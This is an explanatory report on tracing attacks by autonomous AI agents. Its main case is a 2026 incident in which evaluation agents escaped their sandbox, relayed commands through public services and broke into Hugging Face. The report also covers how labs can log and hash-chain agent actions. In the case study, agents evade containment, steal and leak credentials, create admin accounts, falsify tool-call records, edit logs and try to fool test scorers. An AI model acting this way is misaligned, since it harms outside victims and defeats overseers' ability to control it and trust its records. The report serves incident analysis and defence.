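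A relay can add misleading identification. If the university's workstation has a key for signing its own requests to the hospital, an agent that controls the workstation can sign commands with that key. The hospital then receives a valid university signature on a command that the lab's agent wrote. An unsigned command doesn't show whether an AI wrote it, because most people and programs don't sign their requests, and an operator who wants to hide won't adopt the signing system.

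Signatures are therefore most useful at the first relay. If the shop stored the signed request with its logs, it could later prove that the lab's key had signed it, even if the lab had lost its egress log. The hospital would still have to trace the attack back to the shop first.

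## A traced case: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its production systems. The company had recovered records of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but didn't know which model the agent used or who was running it. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that the attack had probably come from its own tests. The two companies made the connection by comparing their findings, not by following traffic from relay to relay.

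### The path

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software through a package server that OpenAI ran. OpenAI reports that from 8 July agents used this server to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

They then took over a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The customer had published a service that let anyone run code without a password. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform (quoted in Willison, 2026).

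Hugging Face published a full account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the hijacked sandbox as the base for the whole campaign. The sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's internal machines, so the agents passed commands and results through public services. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists services including sites that record web requests, sites for sharing text and files, and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI describes one arrangement in which a program on Hugging Face's machines checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset.

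The agents also stored credentials and other files in an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to one of the service's users, whose credentials the agents had found in a public archive of leaked text.

| Place | Who ran it | What investigators later got from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' sandboxes | OpenAI | transcripts of the runs |
| Package server | OpenAI | the agents' messages to one another |
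| Hijacked sandbox | a Modal customer | some of the agents' logs |
| Storage account | a user of Organization 1 | Hugging Face credentials |
| Public services | various companies, including Hugging Face | encoded commands and results |
| Production machines | Hugging Face | platform logs |

The public datasets worked as store-and-forward relays. An investigator normally has to ask a relay's operator for its records, but here Hugging Face was both the victim and the operator.

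### What Hugging Face could recover

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the hijacked sandbox. The sandbox's service was built to run code that people submitted for evaluation, and OpenAI says the agents could at first run one command per submission. Hugging Face matched the log entries to these submissions and to shell commands. It then compared the entries with its own records from the machines that process datasets and from its API, the interface other programs use to access the platform. In effect, it traced the attack beyond its own network to one hijacked machine.

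In its replay of the incident, Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions, in about 6,280 groups. The first action it recovered dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 on 13 July. According to noze's daily figures, 44 per cent of the actions took place on 11 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face said most of the actions failed, so the total does not measure damage. The total is a minimum because the company had only some of the sandbox's logs.

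Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had split their programs and results into pieces and encrypted them. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found after reproducing the encryption key. A victim that searched only for readable text would therefore have underestimated how many credentials it had lost and had fewer indicators to compare with anyone else's.

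Hugging Face used AI for most of this work. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety systems blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days.

By 16 July, the company knew a lot about what the agents had done, but it still couldn't name the operator because nearly every identity it could have found along the path belonged to someone else. The hijacked sandbox belonged to a Modal customer. The agents had used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, so the account names attached to those actions belonged to other victims. The agents' behaviour suggested a harness built for security research, but many people could run such a harness with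 any model.

The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. This suggested that somebody was testing an agent's hacking ability, but it didn't show which organisation was running the test.

Hugging Face's records contained one direct reference to OpenAI, the hostname of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed the hostname or understood whose server it was. The 16 July announcement included no hostnames or account names, so OpenAI's staff could not have recognised their server from it.

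### What happened at OpenAI

The dates below follow OpenAI's technical report, except for the period of the recovered actions, which comes from Hugging Face.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside the research network | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the package server, and take it offline | |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | |
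| 9–13 July | Agents attack from the evaluation | Period of the recovered actions |
| 16 July | | Announces an intrusion by an unidentified agent |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
| 19 July | Another alert leads staff to stop the evaluation | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials and contacts the company | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
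| 21 July | Announces that its models were involved | |

Willison (2026) lists the customer inquiry under 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*. That timeline is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference before it published the written report.

The alert of 27 June came almost two weeks before the intrusion. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were exchanging messages through the package server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Agents had taken over the package server on 26 June, but staff discovered this only on 5 July. OpenAI then rebuilt the server and closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found others.

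When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it already knew that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had broken out of their intended limits, and Hugging Face had just described an attack by an autonomous agent. But OpenAI asked only whether the attack had affected its data. The people who sent the inquiry may not have known about the earlier findings. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and that some early signals could, in hindsight, have prompted a faster response.

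The alert of 19 July concerned unusual requests involving the package server's access rights, made while agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Some of it came from agents that ran a different internal model and had found keys and code left behind by the earlier agents.

OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion because a separate attack, six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face, led to an alert. Without that attack, the connection might have been found only if Hugging Face had recognised the hostname or someone had later reviewed the transcripts.

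### How the two investigations met

After the alert, OpenAI's staff examined an earlier ExploitGym run that had left a file on Organization 1's service. The file led them to the storage account, and they found credentials for Hugging Face among the files they preserved from it. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems.

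Hugging Face also reported that OpenAI's hostname and the same storage account had come up in its investigation. The companies now had three matches:

| Indicator | Whose it was | Where OpenAI found it | Where Hugging Face found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Hugging Face's | files from the storage account | among the credentials it knew an attacker had taken |
| Package server's hostname | OpenAI's | its own server | its investigation of the intrusion |
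| Storage account | a user of Organization 1 | a file left by an earlier run | its investigation of the intrusion |

Across the first two matches, each company held something that came from the other. The third was a place that both investigations had reached independently. OpenAI's report says only that the credentials made it possible that the companies were investigating the same incident, and it treats the hostname and the account as further support. This caution is reasonable because more than one intruder can obtain the same credential.

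Once OpenAI had found the credentials, connecting the two cases took only one day. Nobody had to obtain records from the request-capture sites or the file-sharing services, or work out the order of the relays. But the companies had to talk to each other to make the connection, and they did so only because OpenAI wanted to warn Hugging Face about the credentials.

None of the main published accounts (OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's announcement and the summary of its later account) mentions using flow correlation to trace the attack. The announcement says that the "correlation" of signals revealed the compromise, but this means combining security alerts. noze reports that Hugging Face also used network flow logs to rule out the possibility that the agents had copied an internal database in bulk. That check depends on how much data left, so it doesn't require matching two flows.

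Flow correlation would probably have worked poorly here anyway, because the program on Hugging Face's machines collected its commands by polling, which hides their original timing. It might have worked better between OpenAI and the hijacked sandbox, where the agents eventually had an interactive shell. But even a perfect match there would have led only to the package server, which many agents shared.

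The two companies' accounts differ on when the agents gained full control of the hijacked sandbox. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's account, they were running commands with that level of control from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's chronology puts the first confirmed access of this kind at 11:34, about seven and a half hours later. The earlier time is plausible because Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself and OpenAI's wording allows for earlier, unconfirmed access. The discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on the attribution, which rests on the matching indicators and OpenAI's transcripts, but it matters for establishing which run reached the sandbox first.

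### Which models and which runs

Once OpenAI had identified itself as the operator, investigators could look for the models and runs in its records. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August.

Greenblatt and the METR staff found that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were running an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. About 5 per cent were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, but with its safeguards against hacking switched off for the test. They couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models.

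These are percentages of agents, not of actions or damage. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so 5 per cent is roughly 35. OpenAI attributes the main route into Hugging Face to the internal model. It also reports that a GPT-5.6 agent ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines by repeating a method another agent had developed, and that others read small amounts of private data. Knowing that most agents used a different model would be of little help to a victim who lost data to one of these agents.

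OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts for both models, so they did not have to recognise either by its style. The transcripts were chosen mainly by searching ExploitGym runs for references to the part of the package server where the agents left their messages. This search produced 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for about 10 per cent of these transcripts, twice its share of the attackers, presumably because the search found every agent that had used the message board, whether or not it joined the attack.

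They could also trace some of the decisive steps to particular agents, which had given themselves names on the message board. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. Early the next day, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds joined in. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 became the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

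To connect such a name to a run, an investigator has to find the transcript in which the agent wrote the message. Greenblatt and the METR staff checked how often this was possible in a random sample of 100 messages. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, although many of the transcripts had gaps.

The trace therefore leads to many runs. JAN183411 ran the code, but built on a method that 38148c had found and another agent had shared. An investigator could draw this as a provenance graph, with an edge from each agent to the messages it wrote and from each message to the agents that read it. The graph would soon suffer from dependency explosion, because the board held more than 70,000 messages and files, and an agent that had read a thousand of them might have used only one.

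Much of this structure was invisible to Hugging Face. Its announcement described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, while the summary of its later account refers throughout to "the agent". The company could reconstruct the commands in detail but could not tell how many runs had issued them.

The transcripts also changed the account of the motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the solutions to their test. Greenblatt and the METR staff, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI, which had the same transcripts, puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two aims are compatible, but an investigator with only the commands would have had trouble telling them apart.

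The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so Greenblatt and the METR staff delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They did not notice it lying to them but could not rule that out. They also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is a greater weakness for the conclusions about motive than for the division by model, which appears to rest on OpenAI's record of which model produced each transcript.

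The models and runs are known, but it is still not settled who should be held responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet.

### Evidence from outside the two companies

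In September, outside researchers found a large set of traces that neither company had published. Three of the researchers work at Parse, a startup. On 11 September they learned that internal OpenAI agents had tried to use Parse's product in June, and they began searching public records of scanned web links for other signs of the agents. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes what they found.

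The agents had used a public link-shortening service to store programs in pieces. Each link held one piece and pointed to the next. The first set the researchers reassembled was a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. A second set referred to OpenAI's package server. Over the next two weeks, the researchers reassembled more than 80,000 items. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched evidence from its own investigation. It already knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list of links, which had remained public for over two months.

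This discovery supports the attribution with evidence that neither company had supplied. Like the 20 July match, it depends on finding references to both organisations in one place. But the researchers had an advantage over Hugging Face's staff in July because they already knew which two organisations to look for. Someone who found the same links on 12 July could have seen that they concerned Hugging Face, but would have had to recognise the package server to suspect OpenAI.

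OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. Some less severe cases were discovered differently. In its own investigation, OpenAI found that on 26 May agents in an unrelated project had used six exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face and had set up a relay there. Because OpenAI could start from its own agents' activity, it did not have to determine which lab was responsible.

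Organisations that test agents may also need to trace their actions. Greenblatt and the METR staff cite an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. A tester that runs the agents itself already knows which model is involved, so it has to trace in the opposite direction, from the transcript to the people whose machines or accounts the agents used. Those people may not yet know that anything has happened.

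## What a lab must record in advance

OpenAI could identify the models and runs behind the July 2026 intrusion only because it still had their transcripts. Nobody can recreate such records after an attack, so a lab has to decide what to log before one of its agents escapes.

### A record for each tool call

Suppose run 614 breaks into the shop's server at 1:58. The table shows what the lab would want to have recorded about the tool call that did it. Input means what the harness passed to the tool, and output means what the tool returned.

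| Field | Example | What investigators can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 01:58:07.21 UTC, accurate to 0.05 seconds | match the call to an entry in the shop's log |
| Run and call number | run 614, call 2,203 | tell this run from others with the same model, or notice missing calls |
| Checkpoint | hash of the weight files | tie the run to one version of the model |
| Harness version | 3.8.1 | work out how the harness handled the model's request |
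| Input | the command, or its hash | match the command that the shop recorded to the model |
| Output | the result, or its hash | check that the command ran and what came back |
| Credential | fingerprint of run 614's proxy key | tell which run sent a request through a shared proxy |
| Outgoing connection | proxy port 41872 to the shop, 18 kilobytes sent | tie the command to traffic that left the lab |

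The checkpoint field needs a hash because a lab may keep training a model under the same name. The lab also has to keep the weights if it wants to test that version later. After the July intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and restricted access to the internal model, so Greenblatt and the METR staff could read its transcripts but couldn't run it.

The harness version matters when two records disagree. If the shop received the same command three times and the transcript contains it once, somebody else may have sent the other two. But if version 3.8.1 automatically retries a failed connection twice, the retries would account for the extra commands.

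A hash of the input or output takes about 32 bytes, however long the text is. If the shop sends the lab a command from its log, the lab can hash it and look for a match, but the text must be identical, down to the spaces. The lab can't recover the command from the hash, so hashes can confirm a suspicion but are little use for finding out what a run was doing.

The lab should record the credential as a keyed hash, which is a fingerprint computed with a secret key, because a log of working passwords would be a target for thieves. It should also fingerprint credentials that it didn't issue, because agents find some and create others. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made for themselves.

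The outgoing connection is the hardest field to fill in, since a harness may not track what a command does after it starts. One message in the sample that Greenblatt and the METR staff traced came from a background program, about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. They found the tool call that had started the program. To trace connections this way routinely, a lab needs a small provenance graph for each sandbox, showing which call started each process and which process opened each connection.

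### Many runs behind one proxy

Suppose 1,200 runs reach the outside world through one proxy, which forwards 50 requests a second. The shop logged the break-in at 1:58:07, but its clock may be up to two seconds ahead of or behind the lab's. The matching request could therefore be any of the 200 in a four-second stretch of the proxy's log. The lab can rule out requests to other destinations, but that won't help much if hundreds of agents are attacking the same target, as they were in July.

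The 200 log entries show which run sent each request only if each run has its own credential. The lab then knows which transcripts to open and can search them for the command that the shop recorded. An unusual command will probably appear in only one transcript, which narrows the 200 requests to one.

If a common command appears in many transcripts, the lab can look for a run that fits several events in the shop's log. If the runs are equally active, each sends a request every 24 seconds on average, and about 15 per cent of them send at least one in any four-second period. The table shows how many innocent runs would fit by chance, assuming that the runs act independently.

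| Events compared | Innocent runs expected to fit them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 184 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 |

After five events, the responsible run is probably the only one left. Agents working on the same task tend to be busy at the same times, so a real case would need more than five. If runs share a credential, extra events don't help, because the lab can't tell whether two requests came from the same run.

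More accurate clocks also shorten the list. If the two clocks agreed to within a hundredth of a second, only about one request would fit. The lab controls only its own clock, but it can correct for the difference between the two once it has matched one event in some other way.

Port numbers can make the clocks almost irrelevant. A proxy on a typical Linux machine opens each connection from one of about 28,000 ports. If both the proxy and the shop logged the port, the chance that any of the other 199 requests had used the same one would be less than 1 per cent. Many web servers don't log the port unless their owners change the settings.

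One run can still copy another's key. The lab can catch some of this copying by also logging which sandbox each request came from, since a request with run 614's key should not come from run 202's sandbox.

OpenAI says it designed its research environment to reduce several risks, including "insufficient attribution" of a model's network activity. Yet the package server couldn't distinguish the many workloads that shared its credential. OpenAI removed this credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, just before the intrusion began, to stop agents from using it to gain administrator rights. According to OpenAI's chronology, on 9 July the server issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, which are no better than a shared credential for telling runs apart.

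Greenblatt and the METR staff needed a search of more than a thousand transcripts to find out which agent had written a message on the board. If the server had logged a credential unique to each run, they could have looked up the agent in most cases.

### The records from July 2026

Greenblatt and the METR staff received roughly 1,300 transcripts with approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told them it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget, so they estimated them. Agents sometimes learned the time during a run, for example from a command that prints the date or from a web server's reply. Often they could do so only because they had internet access they weren't supposed to have. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spaced the other actions evenly between them.

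To test the method, they took about 139,000 of the fixed points and estimated each one from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The fixed points tend to cluster, so this test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are over long stretches without any. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. In that small sample, the fixed points were accurate to within a few seconds and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

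Such estimates are accurate enough to put the stages of an attack in order, but not to pick out one request at a busy proxy. At 50 requests a second, an error of 12 seconds either way leaves 1,200 candidate requests, and an error of five minutes either way leaves 30,000.

Most of the transcripts also had small gaps. Some apparently ended too early. In others, the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it worked, had gone back to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. One agent found messages on the message board that it had written but didn't remember sending. Greenblatt and the METR staff estimate that these resets erased the record of 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity, and that the transcripts cover a bit over 90 per cent of what happened on the board.

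They could estimate the coverage only because they had a second record, a copy of the board. Of the 100 messages in their sample, they traced 93 to the exact tool call. For six more, they had the agent's transcript but couldn't find where the agent wrote the message. They couldn't trace the last one.

This check had already exposed a much larger gap. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. When the investigators tried to trace messages about the attack, they found that most of the messages' writers weren't in the set. OpenAI repeated the test, estimated that the set's coverage was roughly 30 per cent, and then supplied the larger set. Without the copy of the board, perhaps nobody would have noticed that most of the activity was missing.

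Agents had falsified tool-call records in over 7 per cent of the transcripts, in what looked like small tests. In a report published the same day, OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both findings can be true if OpenAI meant different logs, or only the training runs it discusses in the same passage, but it doesn't explain this in the report.

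OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it by 19 July, so they could have changed or deleted old messages before the copy was made. Greenblatt and the METR staff thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Agents in the July runs often edited log files in their own containers. This did not affect the transcripts that investigators read, because a separate system had recorded them. A lab can likewise record every field in the table outside the sandboxes. The server that runs the model can log the model's commands, the proxy can log connections, and the software that manages the sandboxes can log when each one starts, stops or resets. None of these systems should let anything inside a sandbox change an entry.

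A recorder outside the sandbox gives a more reliable record of commands than of results. Commands come from the model's server, which the lab controls, but results come from a machine that the agent may control. If that machine returns a false result, the recorder will store it just as it would a true one.

The lab needs to compare its transcripts with independent network records. Suppose a transcript shows run 614 listing the files in a folder, while the proxy's log shows 16 megabytes leaving under the same run's key. Either the transcript is false or a background program is sending data, and someone should investigate. The lab should also check for the opposite mismatch, a download that appears in the transcript but not in the proxy's log. That may be innocent, for example if the file came from a cache inside the lab.

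An agent would have to alter both logs consistently to hide an upload from this comparison. The comparison is much less useful if one administrator account can change both logs, so the lab should keep them on separate systems with separate credentials.

The lab should log every reset, keep the abandoned calls and label what follows as a new branch. Suppose a reset takes run 614 from call 2,310 back to its state after call 2,203. The run will then make a second call 2,204. The reset erases the 107 abandoned calls from the agent's memory, but any changes they made to the shop's server remain.

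### Chaining the entries

Whoever can write to a log can often rewrite it. A hash chain makes this detectable by computing each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

The table shows a chain of four entries. The last column shows the chain recomputed after somebody changed entry 2 to "Run 614 lists the shop's files". The four-character hashes are invented for the example, and real ones typically have 64 characters.

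| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:58:07 Run 614 connects to the shop | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 1:58:31 Run 614 uploads a program | a904 | 3bd2 |
| 3 | 1:59:02 Run 614 starts the program | 51f8 | e67a |
| 4 | 1:59:40 Run 614 closes the connection | d23b | 0c95 |

Changing entry 2 changes its hash and every hash after it. A plain hash chain uses no secret key, unlike the forward-secure log described earlier, so an intruder can recompute those hashes. The new chain is then consistent, and an investigator who had only the altered log would find nothing wrong.

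Depositing the latest hash somewhere else protects the log. If the lab sent d23b to another organisation at 2:00, the altered log, which ends in 0c95, won't match it. Sending a hash every minute takes only 46 kilobytes a day, and the recipient can't read the log from the hashes. Depositing them outside the lab also prevents the lab's own staff from secretly editing the log after a complaint.

If OpenAI had chained the server's log of new messages on the July message board and deposited a hash every day, Greenblatt and the METR staff could have checked whether the entries up to 18 July had been changed.

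Even a chain that matches its deposits leaves several things unproved:

- An entry may have been false when the lab's software wrote it. The falsified tool-call records from July would have passed every check.
- An event may be missing because nothing logged it. A background program's connection leaves no gap in a chain of tool calls.
- Entries since the last deposit may have changed. If the lab deposits a hash every minute, an intruder has up to a minute to rewrite the newest ones.
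- The times may be wrong. The deposit at 2:00 shows that the four entries existed by then, not that run 614 connected at 1:58.

### How much to keep, and for how long

A lab has to log every run because it can't know in advance which ones will matter. Storing the logs is cheap. If 1,200 runs make 5,000 tool calls each, and each record takes 2 kilobytes, the total is 12 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive memory stick. The July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Greenblatt and the METR staff. At the same rate, 30,000 runs would need 300 gigabytes.

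Full transcripts take more space but are still practical to store. The ones from July were often many millions of tokens long. At 5 million tokens each and four bytes a token, 1,200 of them would take 24 gigabytes. Packet times, which the lab would need for flow correlation, are also practical to store. If each of the proxy's 50 requests a second took 20 packets, and each packet's time and size took 16 bytes, a day's records would take 1.4 gigabytes.

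The harder decision is when to delete logs. OpenAI began to understand the intrusion on 20 July. If it had deleted logs after 30 days, its records would have gone back only to 20 June, but agents had been leaving messages on the package server since May and had first used it to reach the internet on 26 May. The first file that OpenAI knows agents wrote to the server dates from 20 April, so a 90-day limit would have missed it by a day.

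Outsiders can take even longer to ask about an agent's actions. When Parse learned in September of the agents' activity in June, a 90-day log would have gone back only to 13 June.

As a compromise, the lab could delete the full text sooner than the other fields. If the times, run numbers, checkpoints, fingerprints, connections and hashes take 300 bytes a call, the 1,200 runs need only 1.8 gigabytes, which the lab could keep for years. The lab could still tell a victim which run had contacted it and confirm a command that the victim supplied, but could no longer find out why the agent had acted. As soon as anyone reports an incident, the lab should stop deleting any records that might relate to it, even if the law doesn't require this.

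Keeping every record indefinitely is also risky, because the record of a successful attack contains the data the attacker took. In July, the results that agents received included Hugging Face's credentials and rows from private datasets. A lab that stores such transcripts has to protect them as carefully as the original data needed to be protected.

### When the agent belongs to a customer

The July agents were OpenAI's own, so customer privacy didn't prevent complete records. Records of a customer's agent are usually split between the model's provider and the customer. The provider can log the time, account, checkpoint, command and result, because these pass through its servers. The customer has the harness version and, if the tools run on its own machines, the outgoing connections. One account may also cover hundreds of runs, which the provider can't separate reliably unless the customer's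 harness sends a run number with each request.

These records may contain a company's source code or a patient's medical history. The longer the provider keeps them, the more a thief or a dishonest employee could steal. Some customers therefore insist on a zero-retention contract, under which the provider agrees not to keep prompts or replies once it has answered.

If such a customer's agent attacked the hospital, the provider would have no text to compare with the hospital's logs. It would probably have billing records showing the account, model, time and number of tokens, which could rule out customers who weren't using the model that night. Timing might narrow the list further over many events, as it does at the proxy, but the delay between a model's reply and its effect at the hospital varies by much more than two seconds.

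The provider could keep a keyed hash of each command instead of the text. It could then search for the query that the hospital recorded without storing anyone's prompts in readable form. But the search would fail if a relay had altered the command even slightly. Because the provider holds the key, it could also guess a command and check whether anyone had sent it. Whether a zero-retention contract allows the provider to keep these hashes depends on its wording, and some customers would surely object.

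Alternatively, the customer could keep the full log and deposit only the hashes with the provider. After an accident, the customer could produce the log, and the provider could confirm that nobody had changed it since the deposit. This suits a company that wants to know why its agent went astray. It does little against a customer who set out to attack the hospital, because they can delete the log or never keep one.

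Some providers may be allowed to keep only the exchanges that an automatic monitor flags. This stores far less private material, but the monitor may miss the first steps of an intrusion because they often look like ordinary work. The record may then begin partway through the attack and not show how the agent got there.

### What OpenAI has said since August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, OpenAI requires it for any use with tools. Automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

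Monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers, so reading the records costs far more than storing them. A lab can monitor every run without keeping every record, because a monitor needs a transcript only while reading it. The announcement also says that OpenAI is improving how it collects security logs, but doesn't list the fields or give a retention period.

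OpenAI goes a little further in the technical report of 26 August. It promises a common baseline of monitoring across its research environments, covering identity and access, network activity and changes to the systems that manage its machines. It is also adding sensors on the machines. Together, the monitoring and sensors could supply the credential and connection fields, and some of the process records that link them to a tool call. After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour, so it evidently keeps many old transcripts already.

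In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines include a section on investigating misalignment incidents. A logging plan would fit well in that documentation, since reviewers could then ask for the plan before the run rather than after an attack.

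The system most relevant to attribution is one OpenAI built to stop models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research workload that uses a model and can halt its output within 35 seconds. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), the monitor sends Control Room the ID of the job to stop. When that job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects all requests for model output.

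Every request to a model must be traceable to a job while the job is running. If OpenAI also stores the job's ID with each reply, it has the link between model and run that investigators need, provided that each run counts as a separate job. The connections that a job's tools open don't pass through the software that runs the model, so OpenAI would still need the proxy's log and a credential for each run to link those connections to a run.

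## Comparing a victim's records with a lab's

The hospital knows which password the intruder used and which query reached its database. The lab knows what its agents did, but neither can read the other's records, so even complete lab logs don't help the hospital until someone at the lab searches them for the right thing. In July 2026, two credentials, a hostname and a storage account connected OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's. OpenAI had only meant to warn Hugging Face about the credentials, but a victim can also seek such a comparison deliberately.

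### Finding a match and testing it

The hospital should first save its records, before routine deletion removes them. It should also keep a copy of any password it replaces, because the old password is still useful as an indicator even though the intruder can no longer use it. The lab should copy evidence before it cleans up, as OpenAI did with the storage account in July.

The hospital then has to choose what to send. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a common way of sorting indicators. Atomic indicators are single items such as an IP address or a domain name, and computed indicators are values such as file hashes. Behavioural indicators are combinations of actions, such as listing the tables and then copying the patients' records 40 seconds later. A lab can search for atomic and computed indicators automatically. Behavioural indicators are harder to search for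 but useful for checking a match afterwards.

It would help if the hospital held back a detail, as police sometimes do to test a confession. It could send the stolen password but not the query, and ask the lab what the run did with the password. If the lab replies with the exact query, the match didn't come from the hospital's own message. The hospital could also add a few invented passwords to its list, because a search that reports finding one of them is faulty.

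An indicator may show whom to ask, as the package server's hostname did in July. Otherwise the hospital has to ask the relays' owners, and perhaps every large provider. Each extra lab adds a chance of an accidental match, as with traffic, so weak indicators are of little use in a wide search.

The lab should search results and stored files as well as commands, and look for encoded versions of each indicator. It should also tell the hospital how much of the lab's records the search covered, because "no match" means little if half the transcripts were missing.

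A match still has to survive other explanations.

| Other explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Somebody else stole the password and the lab's agent found it later | compare the time of the theft with the password's first appearance in the lab's logs |
| Hospital staff pasted the password into the lab's chatbot | see whether it first appears in a customer's prompt |
| The agent and the real intruder both copied it from a public source | search public code, datasets and collections of leaked passwords |
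| An intruder planted the lab's hostname at the hospital | look in the lab's logs for details that only the real attacker could know |

The first explanation resembles the July case, where agents running a different model picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind. An investigator who found those keys in the later agents' transcripts could have blamed the wrong model for stealing them.

### What an indicator is worth

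An indicator is strong evidence if the lab's records would probably contain it had the lab's agent attacked, and almost certainly wouldn't otherwise. This is a rough ranking:

| Indicator in both sets of records | Weight | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A secret that existed only inside the hospital | very strong | the thief may have passed it on |
| A program written for this attack | strong | others can copy it once it is public |
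| A storage account the intruder used | moderate to strong | several people may have its password |
| The hostname of a lab's internal server | moderate | an intruder could plant it |
| A token already exposed on the internet | weak | anybody could have found it |
| A common hacking tool | very weak | many intruders use it |

Rid and Buchanan make the same distinction for shared code. Some modules are so common that they hardly help identify an intruder. But two pieces of malware, Stuxnet and Duqu, shared important modules that few people could have had, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. Working hours and language settings are easy to fake, although investigators still use them to support other evidence.

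In July the agents used both weak and strong kinds of credential, first users' exposed tokens and later production credentials from Hugging Face's machines. An internal secret can also quickly lose its value as evidence. OpenAI says that on 12 July agents placed production secrets in public locations, and other agents downloaded and decrypted them. Investigators therefore need to know when a secret first appears in the lab's records and when it first left the victim's systems.

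The likelihood ratio, which earlier compared packet delays, can also measure the weight of an indicator:

likelihood ratio = P(indicator in the lab's records, if its agent attacked) / P(indicator in the lab's records, if it didn't)

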